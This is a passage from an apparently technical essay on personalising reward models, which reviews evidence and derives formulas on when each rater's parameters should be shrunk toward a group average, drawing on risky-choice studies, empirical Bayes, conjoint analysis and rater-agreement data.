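| Coin toss | −0.69 | −0.69 |

(For prospect theory, the article's text attaches the two group-average figures to the opposite methods. Its conclusion and its scatterplot only make sense with the order shown here.)

Prospect theory predicted choices no better with parameters fitted to each person separately than with one well-estimated group average for everyone. Hierarchical personal parameters predicted best, but they improved on the group average by only about 0.02 per choice. The group average alone gave nearly nine tenths of the improvement over a coin toss. This comparison is rough because Scheibehenne and Pachur tested the hierarchical estimates against the separately fitted ones, not personal parameters against the group average. Some people may also have remembered their answers to the 38 repeated pairs, which could have helped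 the personal parameters.

The apparent benefit of individual parameters depends heavily on the choice of pooled benchmark. A few people had very high values of θ, which pulled up the average of the independent estimates. In TAX that average was 0.58, while the hierarchical group average was 0.14. Forecasts based on the average of the independent estimates were far too confident, and for TAX they scored worse than a coin toss. A researcher who used this average as the pooled model would conclude that individual parameters help a great deal, when most of the gain would come from replacing a bad pooled model.

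Scheibehenne and Pachur also measured the average probability that each model gave to the choice the person made. On this measure, the two kinds of personal estimate differed by less than half a percentage point. The ranking of the group forecasts reversed, with the average of the independent estimates more than 4 points ahead of the hierarchical one. They traced the reversal to the high θ in the independent average. As in the travel results, the average probability gave higher scores to overconfident forecasts. In a simulation with TAX, the log score was best at a θ of about 0.14, close to the hierarchical estimate.

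### Fewer choices per person

Estimating each person's parameters independently is fairly easy with 138 choices per person. To test estimation with less data, Scheibehenne and Pachur reran only TAX, using a random tenth of each person's first session, which left seven lottery pairs with gains, three with losses and four with both. Hierarchical personal estimates now gave the second-session choices an average probability about 4% higher than independent estimates did, whereas there had been no difference with the full data.

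Forecasts from group averages reached 0.66 with either method, even with only 14 choices per person. Part of that score came from the model and the ranges the researchers allowed for its parameters, since TAX scored 0.56 with no data and parameters drawn at random from those ranges. When the researchers made the ranges twenty times as wide, still with 14 choices per person, the hierarchical group forecast fell to 0.63 and the independent one to 0.58. Information about other people is therefore most useful when a person has given few choices and the researcher knows little in advance about plausible parameter values. Reward modellers are usually in that position, because they don't have decades of earlier estimates for the weights on features a network has just learned.

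### Stable parameters and good forecasts

Researchers often judge individual estimates by their reliability, meaning how closely a person's values from one session match those from another. Findings are mixed on whether hierarchical estimation improves reliability.

Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, found that hierarchical estimation made individual estimates significantly more reliable than other common methods did. They explain that several sets of parameters may fit one person's choices about equally well, and independent estimation selects the best-fitting set even when its advantage is tiny. Hierarchical estimation uses the rest of the population to select the more plausible set, which reduces overfitting.

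Scheibehenne and Pachur (2013), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, had found no such gain when they applied TAX to the two-session data. Some people had extreme values in both sessions, which suggests a stable feature of the person, but hierarchical estimation pulled these values toward the group average as if they were probably errors. The clearest case was θ, whose correlation between sessions was 0.74 with independent estimates and 0.29 with hierarchical ones.

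The later article found the same pattern for prospect theory, but the hierarchical estimates were more stable on a second measure of reliability, the typical change in a parameter between sessions relative to its average size. Both results can hold because shrinkage moves people's estimates closer together. Each person's value then changes less from week to week, but shrinkage can also obscure how people rank within the group, which the correlation depends on. The trade-off between parameters seems to have made the shrinkage too strong. When the researchers fixed each person's θ in TAX, the parameter that trades off against it shrank much less.

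Neither kind of reliability guarantees good forecasts. A model that gave everyone the same constant would be perfectly stable but contain no information about individuals. In TAX, the hierarchical estimates of θ preserved the differences between people much less well, yet the hierarchical forecasts had a slightly better log score.

### When group data serve better

If pooled parameters predict almost as well as personal ones when each person makes 138 choices, they may well predict better when each makes only ten or twenty. Cohen, Sanborn and Shiffrin (2008), in *Model evaluation using grouped or individual data*, studied a related question by simulation. They generated data from pairs of competing models of how people forget, categorize and combine information, giving each simulated person different parameters, and checked how often group and individual analyses picked the model that had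 produced the data. With few trials per person, group analysis sometimes picked the right model more often than individual analysis, which psychologists usually prefer because averaging can distort the shape of the data. Smith and Little (2018) discuss this result in *Small is beautiful*, a defence of studies with few participants and many trials each, and add that the two approaches often agree. In studies of fast decisions, for example, fits to averaged response times usually come close to the average of the individual fits.

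Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, compared the two kinds of fit on recognition and categorization experiments and on artificial data. Only fits to individuals recovered the true parameter values with reasonable accuracy, and in complex models they recovered only some of them. Both studies are about finding the right model or parameters rather than forecasting. A simple, slightly wrong model can forecast better than a correct one that has too many parameters for the data.

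*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability in pseudocontingencies* (2026) did test predictions on new data. It concerns a bias in which people infer that two things go together from how common each one is, applied here to beliefs about whether healthy food tastes good. Giving each participant a personal bias strength improved the fit to the first experiment, but a single group value predicted the average beliefs in a second experiment more accurately. The researchers attribute this to overfitting of individual fluctuations. That may be right, but they drew the individual values for the second experiment at random from the first experiment's participants, so they never tested whether a person's own parameter predicts that person's beliefs. The group value also understated how much people differed, as one would expect.

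### Different theories for different people

All of these models assume, perhaps wrongly, that people follow the same theory and differ only in its parameters. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, fitted a mixture of the two theories to choices between lotteries. Expected utility theory has a curve for the value of money but, unlike prospect theory, no probability weighting or special treatment of losses. Both theories had substantial weight in the fitted mixture.

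Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, collected 100 choices from each of 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students, with real money at stake. Some lotteries presented outcomes as losses from money participants had already received. Most people behaved as if they considered only what they would take home after any loss, which contradicts prospect theory. Almost all participants were classified under either expected utility or rank-dependent utility. Rank-dependent utility adds probability weighting to expected utility but treats losses like any other change in the final payment. It described the majority of individuals and was also the best single description of the pooled choices. These classifications are based on how well each theory fit the observed choices, so they do not show that assigning a theory to each person would improve forecasts.

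Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths (2023), in *To each their own theory*, compared how well more than 20 theories predicted held-out choices from each person. They used 300 online participants, who each answered 60 lottery problems five times and saw the outcome after every choice. They fitted every theory to each participant on nine tenths of the data and scored it on the remaining tenth, rotating through all ten parts. Most of the theories were the best predictor for at least some people. The most successful, a flexible relative of prospect theory that changes its curves to suit the problem, was best for almost 60 people. Prospect theory and regret theory, in which people try to avoid outcomes they would regret, also did well.

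This variety may partly be noise. When more than 20 theories are compared on 300 choices, several will finish close together, and which one wins will depend partly on luck. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that luck should mostly affect which of several similar theories wins, and the leading theories are quite different. However, theories that describe different mental processes can predict the same choices. The results changed when the researchers first fitted each theory to the average answers to 10,000 other problems, then adjusted it to the individual. The average error fell or stayed about the same, and fewer theories accounted for most of the wins. Some of the apparent differences between people had therefore come from fitting each theory to too little data.

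They also checked whether people had the same best theory because they had seen similar problems. Among the 1,000 pairs of participants with the most problems in common, 11.5% shared a best theory, against 11.1% expected by chance. Seeing similar problems is therefore an unlikely explanation, although no pair shared more than 25 of their 60 problems. But the figure would also have been close to 11.1% if each person's best theory had been random. A stronger test would be to find each person's best theory in one half of their choices and check whether it was also best in the other half.

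### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis, a market research method, is a more direct precedent for personalised reward models. Researchers describe products by attributes such as brand, size and price, ask people to rate the products or choose between them, and estimate how much weight each person puts on each attribute. A person's score for a product is the weighted sum of its attributes, as in the reward models that give each rater their own weights on shared features.

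Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, simulated consumers whose true weights they knew. They compared a separate model for each person, a hierarchical model in which tastes vary continuously, and a latent class (finite mixture) model with a few classes of consumers. The separate models overfitted. The hierarchical and latent class models were equally good at recovering individual weights and predicting ratings of held-out products, even though the simulations included populations that violated each model's assumptions.

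Natter and Feurstein (2002), in *Real world performance of choice-based conjoint models*, compared survey forecasts with sales, using four commercial pricing studies covering 43 products and about two years of weekly data from shop scanners. Models that allow for differences between people usually beat a pooled model on held-out survey questions, but a hierarchical model and a latent class model predicted actual market shares only about as well as the pooled one. This does not mean that the personal weights were wrong, because sales differ from surveys in many ways, including advertising and what is on the shelf. Market shares also describe a population, so predicting them does not test forecasts for individuals.

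### Reading a person's earlier choices without fitting parameters

A model can also adapt to a person without estimating any parameters for them, by taking their earlier choices as input. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, adjusting only a small set of added weights that are the same for every participant. When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, its input includes the first 49.

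For the main test, the researchers held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment and predicted all their choices. Centaur's log score averaged −0.44 per choice, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64 for the choice the person made. Llama without the extra training scored −0.58 (a probability of 0.56), and a set of established cognitive models, each applied to the experiments it suited, scored −0.56 (0.57). Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, added an option, or tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover.

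These results do not show that using a participant's history works better than fitting personal parameters, because each cognitive model had one set of parameters for all participants. The models were being tested on people they had never seen. Some of them, such as models of learning from reward, updated during the session, but only Centaur could adjust to a participant's lasting traits. Its advantage therefore has at least two sources, a better account of how people in general behave and some adaptation to the individual. The averages do not separate these, but comparing Centaur's predictions of the same choices given the participant's own history and given someone else's would.

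In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues question what Centaur learned. They accept that it predicts choices well, but they found that it behaves differently from people when it has to generate a whole series of choices, because each prediction then builds on its own earlier choices instead of a real person's. This matters a great deal for replacing participants with simulations, but much less for predicting the next choice of a person whose record is available.

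Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions from the text or replaced them with an order to always give the same answer. Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the cognitive models on some of the tasks, although a model that relied on the task instructions should have failed. It may have been using patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a tendency to repeat the last key or to alternate. Such habits help predict a person's next choice in the same experiment, but they are not preferences between the options. Similarly, a rater who tends to pick the response on the left would be predictable, but knowing this would not help a chatbot write a response that the rater likes.

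## How far should a rater's parameters be pulled toward the average?

In the experiments on risky choice, the best forecasts came from estimates between each person's own parameters and the group average. How close an estimate should be to the average depends on how much people really differ and how precisely the data determine each person's parameters.

### Bias and noise

Suppose each rater has a taste for detail, which is how much one extra unit of detail adds to their score for a response. Across raters, these tastes have mean M and variance t. A pooled model uses M for everyone, so its error for each rater is the difference between that rater's taste and M, and its mean squared error is t. This error is a bias, so collecting more choices from each rater doesn't reduce it.

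A separate estimate for each rater avoids the bias but adds noise. If the same rater had judged a different set of pairs, the estimate would have been somewhat different. Its variance across different sets of pairs is the sampling variance, V. If the estimate is right on average, V is also its average squared error.

V falls as choices accumulate. When two responses differ by one unit of detail, a comparison under the Bradley–Terry model contributes p(1 − p) to the information about the rater's taste, where p is the probability that the first response wins. With p near 0.5, that is 0.25 per comparison, so n comparisons give a sampling variance of about 1/(0.25n), or 4/n. (The approximation is rough when n is small.)

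A shrunk estimate puts a weight of w on the rater's own estimate and 1 − w on the average. The noise then contributes w²V to the squared error, and the pull toward the average contributes (1 − w)²t:

error = w²V + (1 − w)²t

The error is smallest where its slope is zero, which means wV = (1 − w)t. Solving for w gives

w = t / (t + V)

and an error of tV/(t + V), which is always below both t and V. The table shows the result for t = 0.25 and V = 4/n.

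| Choices per rater | Weight on own estimate | Pooled error | Personal error | Shrunk error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |

The pooled and personal estimates have equal error at 16 choices, where V equals t. With fewer choices, a developer who must pick one of the two should pool. Shrinkage helps most at 16 choices, where it halves the error. At 4 choices its error is only a fifth lower than that of pooling, and at 64 only a fifth lower than that of personal estimates.

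The break-even point is 4/t, so it rises sharply if raters differ less. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.5, t is 0.04 and a rater has to make 100 choices before a separate estimate is as accurate as the average. A model with several personal parameters needs even more choices, because it has to estimate all of them from the same comparisons. The median Community Alignment rater made 67 comparisons, which could be plenty or far too few, depending on t.

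The weight can be approximate, because any value between zero and twice the best one gives a lower error than pooling. At 4 choices, that range is 0 to 0.4.

The derivation uses only averages and variances, and it finds the best weighted average of a rater's own estimate and the population average. Other kinds of estimate can do better when raters fall into distinct groups. Suppose half of raters have a taste of 0.5 and half have −0.5, which again makes t 0.25. A rater whose own estimate is 0.5 after 16 choices gets a shrunk estimate of 0.25, a taste that nobody in this population has. If the noise is roughly normal, someone who knew about the two groups would assign a probability of 0.88 to the rater being in the first group and estimate the rater's taste as 0.38.

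### Learning the average and the spread from the data

Nobody knows M or t in advance. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins showed how a statistician who faces the same estimation problem many times can learn the distribution of true values from the whole series. One of his examples concerns counts of events, such as accidents per driver. The estimated underlying rate for a driver with x accidents is x + 1 times the number of drivers with x + 1 accidents, divided by the number with x. The formula works for any distribution of accident rates. Robbins called the approach empirical Bayes because the data supply the distribution that a Bayesian would otherwise have to assume.

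In the same year, Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, arrived at shrinkage without assuming any distribution of true values. He considered several quantities, each observed with normal noise of variance 1 and estimated by its observed value. He proved that for three or more quantities, another method has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are. In 1961, James and Stein's *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* gave an explicit formula, which multiplies every observation by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where k is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared observations. Widely scattered observations make S large, so the estimates move little.

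The two approaches give the same multiplier on average. When the true values vary around zero with variance t and V is 1, the average of (k − 2)/S is 1/(t + 1), so the James–Stein multiplier estimates t/(t + V). According to the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, estimating t instead of knowing it raises the total error by a fraction 2/(kt). That is 20% for 10 quantities with t = 1, but about 0.1% for a dataset with over a thousand raters.

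Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, wanted to persuade statisticians that pulling estimates toward the average reduced error enough to matter. They took the batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each in 1970 and predicted their averages for the rest of the season. The formula put a weight of only 0.21 on each player's own record. On a scale that equalised the noise, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the shrunk ones.

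Shrinkage lowers the total error but can increase the error for people far from the average. Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, had an early batting average of 0.400. The formula lowered his estimate to 0.290, but he finished the season at 0.346. In a simulation of ten values in the textbook chapter, shrinkage improved the estimates of the nine ordinary values but nearly doubled the squared error for the tenth, which was far from the rest. Efron and Morris suggest limiting how far any estimate may move from the person's own data. One such limit gives Clemente an estimate of 0.351 and keeps about 80% of the expected reduction in total error. Reward models have the same problem with raters with unusual tastes, who often have the most to gain from personalisation.

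Raters also supply different amounts of data, which the basic formula ignores. Efron and Morris extended it to infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, giving each city a weight based on its sampling variance. The city with the highest observed rate, 29% above expectation, had so few blood tests that its estimate fell to 3.5%. The second-highest city, at 21%, had many more tests, so its estimate fell only to 19% and became the highest. Similarly, the parameters of a rater who made 10 comparisons should be pulled further toward the average than those of a rater who made 200.

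### Shrinkage applied to a reward model

In *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), Raj (2026) used this method to convert a reward model's scores into predictions of each person's ratings. Raj first trained one shared reward model on PRISM comparisons, starting from Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This reward model scored the chosen response higher in 64.00% of pairs from raters outside the training data.

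The next step leaves the reward model alone and fits a straight line for each rater j:

rating = aⱼ × score + bⱼ + noise

The slope aⱼ is how many rating points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. The offset bⱼ reflects how generous the rater is overall. We can estimate both from PRISM's slider scores.

The fitted slopes vary more than the true ones, because noise adds to the real differences between raters. Raj therefore estimates t by subtracting the average sampling variance of the fitted slopes from their variance, and sets t to zero if the result is negative. Each slope then moves toward the average slope with the weight t/(t + V), where V depends on how many ratings the person gave and how much the scores of the rated responses varied. The offsets go through the same procedure with their own t.

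On PRISM, the estimated variance of the offsets was 115.7, so raters' generosity had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The noise in a single rating had a standard deviation of 23.5 points, or a variance of about 552. For an offset, V is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings, so the break-even point is just under five ratings. If someone's first five ratings average 20 points above what the pooled line predicts, the formula adds about 10 points to future predictions. If the average is still 20 points above after twenty ratings, it adds about 16.

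Raj tested the predictions on 1,394 raters who had given at least six ratings each, dividing each rater's ratings into five parts and predicting each part from the other four.

| Prediction | Root mean squared error, in rating points | Change from pooled line |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| Pooled line | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Shrunk line for each rater | 23.33 | −8.6% |

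Most of the improvement came from fitting a line to each rater, and shrinking those lines toward the average added a further 0.4 points. The shrunk lines were more accurate than the separate, unshrunk ones for 77% of raters. They were more accurate than the pooled line for 72% of raters and less accurate for 28%. Even the best predictions were typically off by more than 20 points, so a rater's offset and slope explain only a modest part of the differences in ratings.

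These figures probably overstate the gain on new material. A random split can put one response from a conversation in the training data and another in the test data, and a rater may have been unusually pleased or annoyed throughout that conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, the improvement over the pooled line fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. Training on each rater's earlier ratings and testing on later ones gave an improvement of 7.6%.

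The number of ratings mattered about as the theory predicts, with one exception. Separate lines caught up with the pooled line only at 20 ratings per person, while shrunk lines were ahead from five onward. At about three ratings, the shrunk lines did worse than the pooled one. This happens only when a weight is more than twice its best value, so the estimated weights must have been far too high for raters with so little data. Raj recommends using the pooled line until a person has five ratings.

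Pulling a rater's parameters toward the average for people of the same age or gender, instead of the overall average, would have made little difference. Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets across six characteristics, including education and political orientation. The only clear relationship was between gender and the offset, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

### Replications and failures

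The closest replication used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, and the error fell by 9.7%. Both PRISM and PluriHarms showed gains with each of three reward models. In another dataset, OASST2, Raj grouped the data by author instead of rater, and the improvement was only 1.2%.

Raj also derived a formula that predicts the gain from the estimated variances and the number of ratings per person. Its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gain on four datasets. The fifth, MultiPref, is the dataset most like the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. On it, the formula predicted a gain of 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the error to the formula's assumption of normal distributions, since MultiPref's raters expressed their preferences on a five-point scale.

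The worst failures came from a test that did not involve individual raters. HelpSteer2 contains ratings of responses on five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, but doesn't identify who gave them, so Raj treated the attributes as if they were five raters. When the reward models were trained to predict coherence, the method cut the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium as the underlying language model. The error was 171% higher than the pooled line's with Llama-3-8B and 110% higher with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was unclear. In the two failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to every response, and a slope fitted to such scores can take extreme values, but Raj did not establish that this was the cause. When Raj trained the models on verbosity instead, the method improved predictions of coherence for all of them, but their predictions of verbosity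 got worse.

We can't infer much from this about how often the method would fail with real raters, because five attributes of one response are different from five people's opinions. But it shows that shrinkage does not protect against a bad shared model. A developer would need to check the spread of the scores before fitting each rater's parameters to them.

### What survives a scrambled reward

A lower error on ratings could mean that the model has learned which responses a person likes, or only how high that person's ratings tend to be. To separate the two, Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the responses. Shrinking the offsets still reduced the error, because a generous rater gives high ratings whatever the reward model's scores are.

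With the real scores, shrunk offsets alone gave an improvement of 7.5% on PRISM, out of the total of 8.6%. Shrunk slopes alone gave 0.7%. So nearly nine tenths of the gain was available from each rater's average mark, without any use of what the responses contained. Only the small remainder depended on the reward model. (On PluriHarms the parts did not separate so neatly: using either one alone made the error worse, and only the two together reduced it.)

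### Why the predicted winner stays the same

Take two responses, A and B, with shared scores r(A) and r(B). For one rater with slope a and offset b, the predicted ratings are a × r(A) + b and a × r(B) + b. Subtract the second from the first:

(a × r(A) + b) − (a × r(B) + b) = a × (r(A) − r(B))

The offset cancels. If a is positive, the result has the same sign as r(A) − r(B), so the response with the higher shared score also has the higher personal score. Because this holds for every pair, any list of responses has the same order under both scores.

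Two raters can give very different marks to the same two responses and still prefer the same one. If the responses have shared scores of 1.2 and 0.8, a rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 70 has predicted marks of 76 and 74, and a rater with a slope of 15 and an offset of 40 has predicted marks of 58 and 52.

Held-out accuracy on pairs therefore cannot change as long as every rater's slope is positive. On PRISM it was 68.34% with both the pooled line and the shrunk ones. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this did not affect the measured accuracy. The figure is higher than the 64.00% for new raters, probably because most of these people had also helped to train the shared model.

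The log-likelihood can still improve, because the slope changes how far the predicted probability is from one half. Raj found that the average loss (the negative log score) on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so the whole gain came from a minority of pairs. Raj attributes this gain to raters with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, as shown above, so any gain on pairs judged by a single rater has to come from the slopes. The large effect on ratings and the smaller effect on choices therefore come from different parameters.

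Better probabilities can help when a language model is trained on a reward, because training uses the size of the scores as well as their order. A badly scaled reward can distort the training even if its rankings are right. Raj also reports relabelling the training comparisons with the corrected scores and retraining two language models on the new labels. Accuracy on new raters' choices rose by 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points. Personal calibration is unlikely to be the cause, so this is probably not an exception to the proof. The corrected and uncorrected scores give the same winner within any one rater's pair, so they would produce the same labels, and the new raters had no parameters of their own. A more likely explanation is that labels from a model are more consistent than labels from people.

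### Which parameters can change a predicted choice

The same reasoning applies to other personal parameters. The pooled model gives A a probability of L(d), where L is the logistic function and d is the difference in shared scores, r(A) − r(B), so it predicts A whenever d is positive. A personal parameter can change that prediction only if it can move the probability across one half.

| Personal parameter | Probability of choosing A | Effect on the predicted winner |
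|---|---|---|
| Offset | L(d) | None, and no effect on the probability |
| Positive scale a | L(a × d) | None |
| Attention q, with a coin toss otherwise | q × L(d) + (1 − q)/2 | None |
| Scale a that may be negative | L(a × d) | Reverses every pair if a is below zero |
| Position bias c | L(d + c) | Reverses close pairs |
| Leaning h toward A's group over B's | L(d + h) | Reverses some pairs from different groups |
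| Weights on several features | L(weighted sum of feature differences) | Reverses pairs where personal and average weights disagree |

The positive scale has a well-known counterpart in image classification. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that rescaling a classifier's outputs by a single number changes its confidence but not its accuracy. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the attention parameter represents the quality of a rater's work. It pulls every probability toward one half but never past it.

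*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale that runs from 1 for an ideal rater, through 0 for one who answers at random, to −1 for one who deliberately answers wrongly. It also reviews models with terms for position on the screen and for bias toward a group of items. Both these terms and a negative scale can change a predicted choice. But a position bias is not a preference, and using a negative scale means assuming that a rater dislikes everything other people like.

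This assumes that the shared scores stay fixed while the personal parameters change, as they do in PEBS. If a developer estimates both together, personal scales can alter the shared ranking, because erratic raters have less influence on it. Shejole and colleagues tested this on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older. The ranking put 79.01% of pairs in the right order with a plain Bradley–Terry model and 79.21% with personal scales. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the figure rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The advantage was much larger when they added many artificial raters who answered at random or dishonestly.

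*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) describes a similar effect in experts' judgements of answers to questions about mental healthcare. When the model included an offset and a slope for each expert, the answer that the question's writer preferred always ranked among the top three of five. Without them, it sometimes ranked last. Both studies compare the shared ranking with an outside standard, such as a person's real age, but neither measures whether the model predicts an individual rater's choices better.

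That leaves feature weights as the main way to represent differences in taste between raters. For weights, unlike scales, the amount of shrinkage affects the predicted choice. In the earlier example of the taste for detail, with t = 0.25, if the average taste is 0.5 but one rater's own choices give an estimate of −0.5, the shrunk estimate after 4 choices is 0.3, so the model still predicts that this rater will choose the more detailed response. After 16 choices the estimate is exactly zero, and after 64 it is −0.3. A rater whose own estimate is only −0.1 has to make more than 80 choices before the prediction changes. With little data per person, a properly shrunk personal model will therefore mostly predict the same winners as the pooled one.

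The average rater's weights are a good target for shrinkage because they come from other people's data. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead shrinks toward equal weights on every feature. Its method infers a rater's weights from comparisons and uses them to blend several specialised language models. It makes the weights add up to one and estimates the rater's scale separately, because otherwise doubling all the weights would have the same effect as making the rater more decisive. With up to 100 comparisons, the shrunk weights varied less from one sample of choices to another than unshrunk weights did, but the simulated raters often preferred the output produced with unshrunk weights. The target may be part of the reason. If few raters care equally about every feature, shrinking toward equal weights makes the estimates more stable without making them more accurate.

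## How accurate could predictions for one rater be at best?

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same two responses again, so even a perfect estimate of a rater's tastes would not predict every choice. How much a personal prediction can improve on a pooled one also depends on how much raters differ. If they all prefer the same response, a pooled model already does as well as possible.

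### The best pooled guess and the best personal guess

Barreto and colleagues compare the two with a simple game. A player picks response A or B, a user drawn at random then chooses between them, and the player wins if the two picks match. Let p be the probability that a given user chooses A. A player who has to pick before learning who the user is should pick the more popular response, and wins with probability max(average p, 1 − average p). A player who knows the user can pick that user's favourite, and wins with probability max(p, 1 − p). Averaged over users, this gives

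average of max(p, 1 − p) ≥ max(average p, 1 − average p)

because a user's own favourite is at least as good a guess for that user as the popular response.

Knowing who the rater is doesn't raise the best possible accuracy on a pair if all raters favour the same response, even if some favour it more strongly than others. Suppose half of raters choose A with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.6. The best guess is A for every rater, and it is right 77.5% of the time. Personal predictions can therefore improve held-out accuracy only on pairs where some raters favour A and others favour B.

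The table compares two imaginary populations judging one pair, A and B. In the "divided" population, 60% of raters favour A, 40% favour B, and everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time, so A gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the choices. In the "undecided" population, every rater chooses A with probability 0.58.

| | Divided raters | Undecided raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that go to A | 58% | 58% |
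| Accuracy of the best pooled guess | 58% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the best personal guess | 90% | 58% |
| Chance that two different raters agree | 51% | 51% |
| Chance that one rater repeats a choice | 82% | 51% |

Personalisation could add 32 percentage points in one population and nothing in the other. Yet if each person chooses only once, the two populations produce the same data, however many people take part. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the same people again. (Choices on other pairs can stand in for exact repeats, but only if the model is right about which pairs appeal to the same tastes.)

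### From agreement to accuracy

Call the rate at which raters repeat their own choices r, and the rate at which two different raters agree b. A rater who picks their favourite with probability q makes the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to r and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

For the divided raters, r is 0.82, so the formula correctly gives a q of 0.9. *TripScore* (2025) applies a version of the formula for three possible answers to expert judgements of travel plans. Two annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, from which the paper infers that a typical annotator gives the true answer 83.9% of the time. This inference treats every disagreement as a mistake about one correct answer, whereas personalised models assume that some disagreements reflect real differences between people. Applying the formula to one person's repeated choices doesn't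 require assuming that everyone shares one correct answer.

In practice q varies between raters and between pairs, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the average accuracy of the best personal guess. The lower limit is r, reached when raters always give the same answer on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

The difference between r and b limits the gain from personalisation. It equals twice the variance of p across raters, averaged over pairs. Averaged over raters, the gain from knowing p is at most the average distance between a rater's p and the mean, which is never more than the standard deviation of p. Therefore

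gain in accuracy ≤ √((r − b) / 2)

This allows a gain of up to 39 points for the divided raters, who actually gain 32, and no gain for the undecided ones. A gap between r and b doesn't guarantee a gain, because the gap also appears when raters share a favourite but differ in how strongly they prefer it.

These formulas assume that raters have forgotten their earlier answers and that their tastes haven't changed. Remembering an answer raises r and makes raters look more predictable than they are. A change of taste lowers r, although a model given recent choices could account for some of the change.

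### Agreement between raters

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collects earlier figures for how often two people prefer the same option: 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for chatbot responses judged on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, showed each of 1,000 of the helpfulness pairs to three new raters, whose choices matched the original ones 59% of the time.

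This experiment recorded what raters read by blurring the text until they moved the mouse over it. Raters who disagreed with each other had switched between the two responses more often and read more slowly. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from close calls rather than firm differences in taste.

A model can predict an expert's choices better than a second expert does, because it can learn which option most experts prefer, while a single expert sometimes holds a minority view. Agreement between raters is therefore not a ceiling for a model, though researchers often treat it as one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does so for 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, each judged by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper's model reached 65.7%. The formula for q, with b in place of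 r, puts the best pooled accuracy on individual verdicts between 71% and 83%.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between AI-generated graphic designs, uses a more suitable measure, the average share of a five-person panel that voted with the majority, which was 74.1%. A pooled model gives one answer per pair, so it can't match more of the panel's votes than this. Some majorities arise by chance, though, and the average would be 69% even if all five people chose at random.

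None of these numbers limits how accurate a personal model could be, because people who disagree with one another may each be consistent. Broukhim and colleagues' own experiment doesn't establish a limit either. They took 100 prompts from PRISM with two responses each and had about nine people score every response from 1 to 100. Differences between the responses accounted for only 24% of the variation in a single reader's scores. The average of nine readers was much more reliable, at 0.74 out of a possible 1. The other 76% of the variation in single scores combines differences in how generously readers score, differences in taste, and momentary noise. Nobody scored the same response twice, so the data can't show how much of that 76% a personal model could predict.

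### Asking the same person again

Researchers rarely ask raters to repeat their judgements. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. More than half were about machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 didn't say clearly how long the researchers waited before repeating the items. In most of the others, raters saw the items again within a single session, when they may still have remembered their answers.

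*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) appears to be the only study that directly retested people's choices between chatbot responses. Participants compared two answers to prompts from their own ChatGPT history, one written with the chatbot's memories of them and one written without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

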